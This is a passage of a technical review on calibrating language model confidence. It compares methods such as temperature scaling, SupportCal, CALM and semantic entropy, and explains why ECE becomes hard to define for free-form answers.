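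The table gives average ECE for twelve post-trained models on MedMCQA and seven on MathQA. CAPE, another label-free method, averages a model's predictions over different orders of the answer options.

| Test | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.319 | 0.180 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA | 0.264 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the base model, and SupportCal's weights add a little more. The DACA figures come from Luo and colleagues' own rerun of that competing method. They did not test a temperature fitted to labels, so it is unclear how far either method falls short of ordinary temperature scaling.

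CAPE did better than SupportCal for some models. With Llama 3 8B on MathQA, its ECE was 0.018, compared with 0.061 for SupportCal. However, CAPE needs several runs of the model for every new question, while SupportCal needs no extra computation once $T$ is fitted.

The label-free methods work less well on some tasks. On TweetEval, where models classify the sentiment of tweets, average ECE was still 0.151 with SupportCal and 0.166 with DACA. A temperature matched to a base model can hardly give better calibration than the base model has on the task. Both methods also need a fixed list of answers and access to the base model, which many companies don't release.

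### Retraining the model

Xiao and colleagues, who attributed overconfidence to preference collapse, proposed calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) in 2025. CFT trains the post-trained model further on labelled questions, with a loss that combines log loss and a calibration term. This term groups answers by confidence and pushes each group's confidence towards its accuracy.

Jin and colleagues, four of whom also worked on CFT, then developed CALM, which trains a small set of added weights and gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset, as in vector scaling. The lower level of training adjusts the weights to minimise log loss on the training data. The upper level chooses the multipliers and offsets that make predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible, while keeping the weights close to the lower level's optimum. This spread is measured by the entropy of the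 predictions, so the upper level needs no labels.

Maximising entropy alone would make every option equally likely. Jin and colleagues rely on the models starting out overconfident. As entropy rises, confidence falls to the right value before it becomes too low, and the lower level is meant to stop it from falling too far.

They compared both methods with plain temperature scaling on exam questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and two science tests. All four models had gone through preference training or RLHF. One setting used only Alpaca for training or fitting, and the other used exam questions like those in the test.

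| Model | Uncorrected | Alpaca: temperature | Alpaca: CFT | Alpaca: CALM | Exams: temperature | Exams: CFT | Exams: CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.237 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.253 |

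When exam questions were available for fitting, plain temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of the three methods for every model. It took less than a minute, while CALM took about two hours on one GPU. When only Alpaca was available, CALM was best for three models and plain temperature scaling for OLMo.

CALM's advantage with Alpaca is less certain than it looks. When Jin and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, ECE averaged 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121) and 0.110 for Llama (standard deviation 0.085). The results for Vicuna and OLMo were stable. Jin and colleagues also chose CALM's training settings for each model by lowest ECE, and the values they list for the chosen settings are identical to the final test results. This suggests they used the test questions to choose the settings, which would favour CALM.

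Retraining also changes the answers. After CALM training on Alpaca, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's from 66.8% to 64.5%, while the other two models changed by less than a point. Much of Mistral's trade-off comes from using separate multipliers and offsets. With a single multiplier and offset for all tokens, its accuracy stayed at 59.9%, but its ECE was 0.314.

Training on exam questions with CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, more than CALM did, but left ECE at about 0.24 for all four models. CFT's calibration weight was fixed in these tests, so tuning it might have helped. A user who wants the higher accuracy could apply temperature scaling after the fine-tuning, but Jin and colleagues don't report that combination.

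Another experiment tested transfer on free-form questions, with training on one set of trivia and testing on another. Confidence was estimated by sampling several answers and counting how many had the same meaning. Average ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.067 with CALM and rose to 0.111 with the best version of CFT. The test used only 300 questions, so the improvement could be due to chance, and it did not include temperature scaling.

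### When the provider hides token probabilities

All of these methods need the model's probabilities, and some need its internal state or its weights. If a company provides only text, a user can still ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This stated confidence is often poorly calibrated without correction. In Shen and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2-Chat on MMLU, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.315, compared with 0.260 for the uncorrected letter probabilities.

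Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, applied temperature scaling to stated confidences from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. A single number is enough here because there are only two outcomes, right and wrong. For a stated confidence $s$, the corrected value is

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

At $T = 3$, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.73. Fitting $T$ requires a set of questions with answers already marked right or wrong.

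They also trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. The classifiers used the model's stated confidence, the disagreement among 20 more answers to the same question, and its record on the 20 most similar questions in a labelled set. The table gives the results for the largest GPT-4.1 model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

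| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, temperature | ECE, classifier | AUROC, stated | AUROC, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.743 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.895 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.632 | 0.782 |

Across three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four tests, the fitted temperature gave a lower ECE than the classifier in five cases and tied in one. It did worst on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One possible reason is that dividing by $T$ can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model's stated confidence is 0.90 on questions it gets right 30% of the time, a temperature can lower that confidence only to about 0.5.

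The temperature also keeps the stated confidences in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. The classifier can change it because it uses other information about each question. On SimpleQA, the classifier raised AUROC from 0.632 to 0.782 with the 20 extra answers per question. Without them, its AUROC was 0.667 and its ECE was 0.088, still about half the ECE of the fitted temperature.

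## Why the tools break down on free-form answers

Free-form answers create three problems for ECE and temperature scaling, each of which has to be solved separately. The model's confidence in an answer no longer has one obvious definition. Changing the temperature can change which answer ranks first. Computing ECE also requires someone to judge whether each answer is right.

### Free text with a fixed list of labels

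Problems arise even when the possible answers are known, if the model can write something else. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* used nine datasets of requests to voice assistants, banks, shops and similar services. Each prompt listed the valid labels, and the model wrote up to 20 tokens. A response counted as right if it matched the correct label, apart from differences in capitals, articles and punctuation.

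The study measured accuracy on all nine datasets but calibration on only one, MASSIVE, whose 60 labels are mostly one or two words long. The other eight had longer, more varied labels, and models more often wrote answers that weren't on the label list. If the right label is "card arrival" and a model writes "delivery of card" with probability 0.30, that number isn't the model's confidence in any label, and the probability it would have given to "card arrival" is unknown.

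Even the MASSIVE results are approximate, because string probabilities still depend on the length of the label. One small reasoning model scored zero because it used up its 20 tokens before answering.

Instruction tuning, which usually harms calibration on lettered questions, had mixed effects here. It raised ECE in five of eight pairs of base and tuned models and lowered it in the other three, in one case from 0.220 to 0.085. Tuned models may write the bare label more reliably, which would make their string probabilities easier to interpret, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

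### Several definitions of confidence

The most direct way to extend a classifier's confidence to text is to use the probability of the whole response. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula for a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The length-normalised version, $p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$, is the same geometric mean that researchers used to score answer options. An experimenter could also use the probability of only the first token, or of only the tokens that state the answer.

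These definitions can give very different results. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and each word is one token. The first word is "Canberra" with probability 0.45, "The" with probability 0.30 and "Sydney" with probability 0.20. After "The", the words "capital", "of", "Australia" and "is" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98. The sentence then ends in "Canberra" with probability 0.75 or "Sydney" with probability 0.25.

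| Response | Total | Length-normalised | First token | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

By total probability, the full sentence about Canberra scores slightly below the single word "Sydney". Length normalisation corrects this but creates another error: the sentence about Sydney, at 0.63, now scores higher than the correct one-word answer, because most of its words are easy to predict. The first token can't separate the two sentences, since both begin with "The". The answer token does separate them, but someone has to find it in the text, and its 0.75 applies only to responses that begin with the five words before it. Across all its responses, the model names Canberra with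 probability 0.64 and Sydney with probability 0.26. No column contains either number, because the probability of each answer is split between two strings.

The gap between total and length-normalised probability widens as responses get longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a total probability of 0.006 but a length-normalised probability (the geometric mean over tokens) of 0.95. Length normalisation can also hide a doubtful fact. If 99 tokens have probability 0.99 and one token, a date, has probability 0.10, the length-normalised probability is still 0.97.

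Some researchers report more than one version of ECE. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They computed one ECE from the geometric mean over all generated tokens and another from the final-answer tokens only. Both compare confidence with success on the whole task, so a low ECE over all tokens doesn't show that every sentence of the reasoning is right. Jiang and Park contrast their method with that of a study that used the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, which would give the sentence about Sydney a confidence of 0.73.

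A question with many right answers causes a different problem, because the model can split its probability among them. Suppose a user asks for any prime number below 20, and the model gives each of the eight primes a probability of 0.12. It answers correctly 96% of the time, but the probability of whichever number it writes is only 0.12. ECE would be 0.84 despite the model's high accuracy. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases wouldn't help, because 7 and 11 are different answers.

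Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call uncertainty that comes from the question itself aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. Standard calibration metrics don't distinguish between the two.

Asking the model to state its confidence avoids string probabilities and works for almost any task. However, the stated confidence depends not only on how uncertain the model is, but also on how the request is worded and how accurately the model puts its uncertainty into words.

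### How temperature can change the answer

Temperature scaling never changes how a classifier ranks its classes or how a language model ranks individual strings. But it can change how the model ranks answers, since the same answer can be worded as several strings.

Suppose answer A has three wordings, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and answer B has one, with 0.4. In total, A has 0.60. Scaling whole strings raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and divides by the sum. At $T = 2$, A has

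$$\frac{\sqrt{0.3}+\sqrt{0.2}+\sqrt{0.1}}{\sqrt{0.3}+\sqrt{0.2}+\sqrt{0.1}+\sqrt{0.4}} = \frac{1.311}{1.944} \approx 0.67.$$

The higher temperature has made the model more confident in A. At $T = 0.5$, A has

$$\frac{0.09+0.04+0.01}{0.09+0.04+0.01+0.16} = \frac{0.14}{0.30} \approx 0.47,$$

so B now ranks first. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.58.

The general rule is easiest to see for an answer with total probability $P$ divided equally among $n$ wordings. Before normalising, its weight after scaling is

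$$n\left(\frac{P}{n}\right)^{1/T} = P^{1/T}\, n^{\,1-1/T}.$$

The first factor is ordinary temperature scaling of the answer's total probability. The second does not depend on how likely the answer is. It raises the weight of answers with many wordings when $T$ is above 1 and lowers it when $T$ is below 1. At $T = 2$, it triples the weight of an answer with nine equally likely wordings. If a wrong answer has a total of 0.30 split equally among nine wordings and the right one has 0.70 in a single wording, the wrong answer rises to 0.66 and overtakes the right one. Raising $T$ above 1, the usual remedy for overconfidence, can therefore lower accuracy.

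Fitting $T$ also loses a guarantee, because the convexity proof by Mattei and Loureiro assumes that only one class is right. If the right answer A has several wordings, the log loss for one question, with $\beta = 1/T$, is

$$L(\beta) = \ln\sum_{\text{all strings}} p^{\beta} \;-\; \ln\sum_{\text{wordings of A}} p^{\beta}.$$

The second derivative of the loss is the variance of $\ln p$ over all strings minus its variance over A's wordings, both under the scaled probabilities. This difference can be negative, so the loss may have more than one minimum.

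Adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings before applying temperature scaling to the totals would preserve the ranking of the answers, provided the experimenter can tell which wordings mean the same thing.

### Scaling each token and scaling whole strings

The calculations above applied $T$ to complete strings. The software that runs language models applies $T$ to each token as the model generates it, which gives a different distribution over strings.

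Scaling whole strings gives a string $x$ the probability $p(x)^{1/T}/Z$, where $Z$ is a single sum over all possible strings. Scaling per token divides by a new sum at every position,

$$Z_t(x_{<t}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The probability of the whole string is then

$$\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}.$$

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this expression to prove that the two methods agree only if the product of the sums is the same for every string. The product generally differs between strings because each sum depends on the text written so far.

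Suppose a response starts with token a or token b, each with probability 0.5. Token a has one possible continuation, while b has ten equally likely ones. There is therefore one string with probability 0.5 and there are ten with 0.05. Per-token scaling at $T = 2$ leaves a at 0.50, because the first choice is between two equal probabilities. Scaling whole strings gives a only

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.5}}{\sqrt{0.5}+10\sqrt{0.05}} = \frac{0.707}{2.943} \approx 0.24.$$

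At $T = 0.5$, per-token scaling again leaves the probability of $a$ at 0.50, while scaling whole strings raises it to 0.91. If $a$ and $b$ begin different answers, the confidence in each depends on which scaling method the experimenter uses.

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the per-token method myopic. In their example, a model gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. A user might lower the temperature to remove the irrelevant answers. But "close door" also loses probability, because its first token has a probability of only 0.3, while "tap" has 0.6. As $T$ approaches zero, so does the probability of "close door", whereas scaling whole strings would give each of the three actions one third.

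Developers use the per-token method because the whole-string sum has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. Whole-string scaling is easy only when an experimenter lists the candidates in advance, as Jiang, Araki and colleagues did with T5 in 2020. A temperature fitted to such a list won't produce the same confidences when used as the sampling temperature.

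Several research groups have tried to approximate whole-string scaling, mostly at low temperatures and to improve answers rather than calibration. Shih and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on reweighted text and report a 10% improvement over per-token scaling on multiple-choice analogies. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that the two methods might produce different reasoning because, at low temperatures, whole-string scaling favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while per-token scaling can favour tokens with many unlikely ones. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), the existing sampling algorithms don't reproduce the intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

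### High temperatures and invalid text

Sampling at a high temperature to correct overconfidence can ruin the text. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, most of them instruction-tuned, to reply with only a random number from a stated distribution, such as a Poisson. They used 36 prompts and seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained a valid number for four of the models.

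| Model | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 99.0 | 77.9 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 95.5 | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 69.1 | 66.3 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 62.6 | 24.5 | 2.0 |

At $T = 3$, no model produced more than 30% valid responses, and at $T = 5$ almost no responses were valid. A temperature of 2.5 corrected the letter probabilities of Anthropic's RLHF model, but most of these models produced few usable numbers at the settings on either side of it.

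The size of the vocabulary explains much of the difference. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99. On a four-option question, where the other three letters share the rest equally, $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.85. If 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally, the same temperature lowers it to

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.99}}{\sqrt{0.99}+50{,}000\sqrt{0.0000002}} = \frac{0.995}{23.36} \approx 0.04.$$

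Real models spread the remaining probability less evenly, so the damage is usually smaller, but it accumulates as the text grows. If each token has a 98% chance of being sensible, a 100-token response has only a 13% chance of containing no stray tokens. The numbers in this experiment were short, so the damage would probably be greater in ordinary prose at the same temperature.

Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that a model's random numbers follow the requested distribution, so they didn't test whether confidence matches accuracy. The collapse in valid output is a problem for both kinds of calibration. An experimenter who estimates confidence from repeated samples can't correct overconfidence just by raising the sampling temperature, because many of the samples would no longer be answers.

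### Errors in grading

When a person or a program grades free-form answers, ECE counts the grader's mistakes as the model's miscalibration.

Suppose a grader rejects 15% of right answers, perhaps because they are worded unusually, and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is $a$, the measured accuracy is

$$a' = 0.85a + 0.05(1-a).$$

Now take a perfectly calibrated model.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
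|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

With this grader, the model looks most overconfident where it is most often right. Grading more answers doesn't help, because the errors don't average out. Temperature scaling would make the model's calibration worse, since a $T$ fitted to these grades would lower confidences that were already correct.

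Lenient grading can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 but is right only 70% of the time. If the grader accepts every right answer and 60% of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 88%, and ECE is 0.02 instead of 0.20.

Both common kinds of grader score some correct answers too low. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that exact match and word overlap with a reference answer miss many correct answers from language models. Using another language model as the judge helps with paraphrases, but a judge that relies only on the reference answer gives low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges can't remove an error they share. Such errors can also lead researchers to select the wrong calibration method.

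Judges are also biased toward longer answers and answers from their own model family, according to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026). The bias toward length could make a model look underconfident on long answers when confidence is measured by total string probability, because long answers have low total probability but the judge is more likely to accept them.

An experimenter who knows the grader's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true accuracy. In the example, $(0.69 - 0.05)/0.80 = 0.80$. Measuring those rates requires people to grade a sample of the answers. The correction also assumes that the rates are the same at every level of confidence, which a bias towards long answers would violate.

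### Partly right answers and long texts

Free-form answers can be partly right, so even a perfect grader can't always label them right or wrong. Suppose 100 questions each ask for three causes of an event. Each response names two correctly and has a confidence of 0.70. If a correct answer requires all three, accuracy is 0 and ECE is 0.70. If two are enough, accuracy is 1 and ECE is 0.30. If each response scores two thirds, the gap falls to about 0.03, but confidence then has to mean an expected score instead of the probability of being right.

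Another approach is rank-calibration error, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. It checks whether responses with higher uncertainty get lower scores on a continuous quality measure, so it needs no boundary between right and wrong. However, because it compares only rankings, it doesn't show whether a confidence of 0.70 corresponds to any particular level of quality.

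The choice of what to grade matters even more for long texts, because the accuracy of the individual claims doesn't determine the accuracy of the whole text. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole text is right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. A stated confidence of 0.95 would then be calibrated for single claims but far too high for the biography. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because the model sometimes confuses two people with the same name, the chance that the whole text is right could be as high as 0.95.

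Grading each claim separately provides the labels for computing ECE, but the result depends on how the grader divides the text. Suppose a text has ten substantive claims, each at confidence 0.90, and seven are true. ECE is then 0.20. If the grader also counts 30 trivial claims, all true and at confidence 1, ECE falls to 0.05, although the substantive claims are just as badly calibrated.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when a model writes out its reasoning, measuring calibration only on the final answer misses confident errors earlier in the text. They recommend evaluating the whole reasoning trace.

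### New metrics or better definitions

Researchers disagree about whether these failures call for new metrics. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) argues that ECE, reliability diagrams and the Brier score suit classification and multiple choice but "break down in open-ended QA". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense dispute this kind of argument, saying that the metrics need only a confidence and a correctness judgment for each answer. The formulas are the same whether the model chose a letter or wrote a sentence, so the difficulty is in defining those two inputs.

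For short factual answers, the second position is more convincing. The remedy proposed in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework* itself supports it. The proposed metric, Sem-ECE, still compares confidence with accuracy, but the experimenter obtains the confidence differently, by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. The result then depends largely on how confidence and correctness are defined. In the example about Australia, the same response had a confidence of 0.06, 0.25, 0.30 or 0.63, so two ECE figures from free-form answers are comparable only if the experimenters used the same definitions.

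The argument is weaker for essays, summaries and advice. For these, the grader may have to give partial credit, which changes what ECE measures, or judge many claims whose errors are related. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* acknowledges that reducing a response to right or wrong loses important detail, and says in its conclusion that defining metrics for open-ended text is an unsolved research problem.

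Many widely used tests don't have this difficulty. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, a program either passes its tests or fails, and a maths problem usually has a final answer that software can check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the benchmarks in those documents already score answers as right or wrong, so the developers would only need to choose a measure of confidence and add a calibration score beside each accuracy figure.

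## Calibration over answers grouped by meaning, from 2023

ECE and temperature scaling both need a list of classes, which a free-form question doesn't have. An experimenter can create one by sampling many of the model's answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing into classes. The largest class's share of the samples is then the model's confidence. Measured this way, pretrained models are often well calibrated on free-form questions, while many post-trained models are overconfident.

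### A worked example with 20 samples

In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the model names Canberra with a total probability of 0.64, split across different wordings. Suppose an experimenter samples 20 responses at a temperature of 1.

| Response | Samples | Answer class |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 9 | Canberra |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 4 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 4 | Sydney |
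| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 1 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 2 | Melbourne |

The three classes have 13, 5 and 2 samples, so the model's answer is Canberra, with a confidence of 13/20, or 0.65. A grader marks that answer right or wrong, and the confidence and grade go into a bin together, as they would for an image classifier.

The estimate is rough. The standard error of a share $p$ from $M$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$, which is 0.11 here and would be 0.07 with 50 samples. The sampling temperature has to be 1, because any other value changes the distribution and therefore the shares.

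### Grouping answers and semantic entropy

In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar automated the grouping. They treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other, which they tested with a small model fine-tuned on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Desai and Durrett used with BERT. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only when it follows a question about the capital of France. The model's judgments matched hand labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage.

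Checking every pair among 20 answers could take 190 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues reduce this number by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing class. Each comparison is also much faster than generating a token with the main model.

They use the classes to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over meanings. If $p(c)$ is the total probability of the wordings in class $c$, then

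$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings, because most of the uncertainty is about wording.

With ten answers per question from OPT, a pretrained model with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

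Semantic entropy ranks answers by risk, but it isn't a calibrated probability. You can't tell from an entropy of 0.33 how often such answers are right, and doubling every entropy would leave AUROC unchanged. Ranking two questions by entropy can also give a different order from ranking them by the top class's share of samples. If 20 samples split evenly between two answers, the top share is 0.50 and the entropy is 0.69. If 16 samples agree and the other four all differ, the top share rises to 0.80, but the entropy also rises, to 0.78.

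Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over calibration measures because the Brier score would require the total probability of every way to express the correct answer, which they considered intractable. Top-label calibration needs only the share of the most common class, which sampling can estimate. Their AUROC was highest at a sampling temperature of 0.5, but that temperature exaggerates the lead of the most common answer and so would distort a confidence estimate.

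The follow-up by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the score on 30 combinations of task and model. The score's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A version that only counts samples did about as well, so the method also works when a company hides token probabilities.

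### Calibration relative to a grouping

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether the shares themselves are calibrated. They define calibration for any function $B$ that assigns each response $y$ to a question $x$ to a class. The model's probability for class $k$ is the total over all the responses in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{y:\,B(x,y)=k} p(y \mid x).$$

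Let $k^*$ be the class with the highest total. The model is calibrated relative to $B$ if

$$P\bigl(\text{the correct class is } k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration relative to $B$ is ordinary top-label calibration if $B$ extracts the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and what Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic calibration if $B$ groups responses by meaning. A model can be calibrated relative to one grouping and miscalibrated relative to another, so a claim that a model is calibrated on free-form answers is incomplete unless it specifies the grouping.

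### Why pretraining could calibrate meanings

Their explanation extends the loss-optimality argument, which says that a model is calibrated if no simple adjustment to its probabilities would lower its log loss. The log loss on a written answer splits into two parts, one for its class and one for its wording within the class:

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) = -\ln \pi_x\bigl(B(x,y)\bigr) - \ln p\bigl(y \mid x, B(x,y)\bigr).$$

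Suppose that on questions where the top class has probability 0.70, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every response in that class by 9/14 and renormalising lowers the class to 0.60. The wording part of the loss doesn't change, and the class part falls by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated relative to $B$ if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected log loss. They also prove an approximate version for more than two classes, a case that Błasiok and colleagues had left open.

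A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't adjust the probability of a whole class directly. It would have to change the probability of each first word according to the classes that word is likely to lead to. If $g$ is the chance that a response with a given opening ends in the top class, the multiplier for that opening is $1 - \tfrac{5}{14}g$ before renormalising. The table applies this to the Australian example, assuming that responses starting with other words never name Canberra.

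| First word | Old probability | Chance of naming Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| The | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

The total for Canberra falls from 0.64 to 0.53. To learn such an adjustment in training, the model must be able to compute how likely it is to name Canberra before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore propose that a model trained with log loss should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the classes. Researchers can check this condition without labels because the model doesn't need to predict which class is correct.

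Only part of this chain has a proof. The equivalence between calibration and loss holds exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining removes every easily learned error, and they support this assumption with earlier partial results. They link predicting the classes to learning the adjustment by showing that a small circuit could compute the adjustment from the model's predictions, but they do not show that training would find it.

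The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. The researchers expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions target misconceptions that people often repeat in writing.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

The condition leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with reinforcement learning or preferences may break this calibration. A chain of thought may also break it, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working it out.

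Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt had five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. They sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1. For most of the maths, software compared the final answers. For the other responses, a language model extracted and grouped the answers. They measured calibration error with Smooth ECE at a fixed width of 0.05.

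Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a sentence. The table gives the calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Post-trained, lowest to highest of the three styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.099 to 0.941 |
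| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.126 to 0.947 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.154 to 0.951 |

A calibration error of 0.94 requires a model to be almost fully confident and almost always wrong. The same models did far better in another style, so the highest figures may come partly from wrongly formatted responses rather than ordinary overconfidence.

Accuracy and calibration error were unrelated among the base models that answered directly, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though, calibration had usually improved with model size. Nakkiran and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their condition for calibration doesn't depend on how much a model knows.

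One comparison separates the stages of post-training by testing Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned version, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the argument, because instruction tuning also minimises log loss. In the Dolly models and the LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca, however, instruction tuning alone worsened calibration. The studies used different measures, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the favourable result for instruction tuning comes from a single series of models.

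To test the condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each adapter had to reproduce the distribution of its model's final answers to GSM8K problems without writing out any working. Calibration error was high where the adapter did this poorly, which happened for all five models when they answered with a chain of thought and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The pattern supports the explanation, but 15 data points from one model family and one benchmark can't rule out some other effect of chains of thought.

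### Chains of thought and the vote

Base models that wrote a chain of thought were underconfident on maths. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of the chains, or fewer, reached it. Suppose that for every problem, 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong answers. Confidence is then 0.60 and accuracy is 1, so ECE is 0.40.

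The same 0.60 would be accurate as the confidence in a single chain, which is right 60% of the time. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether the confidence refers to one response or to the winner of a vote. Raising the temperature would be the wrong correction for the vote, because it would lower a confidence that is already too low.

Post-trained models using a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. A correction fitted on one of these tests would worsen calibration on the other.

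### Choosing and measuring with the same samples

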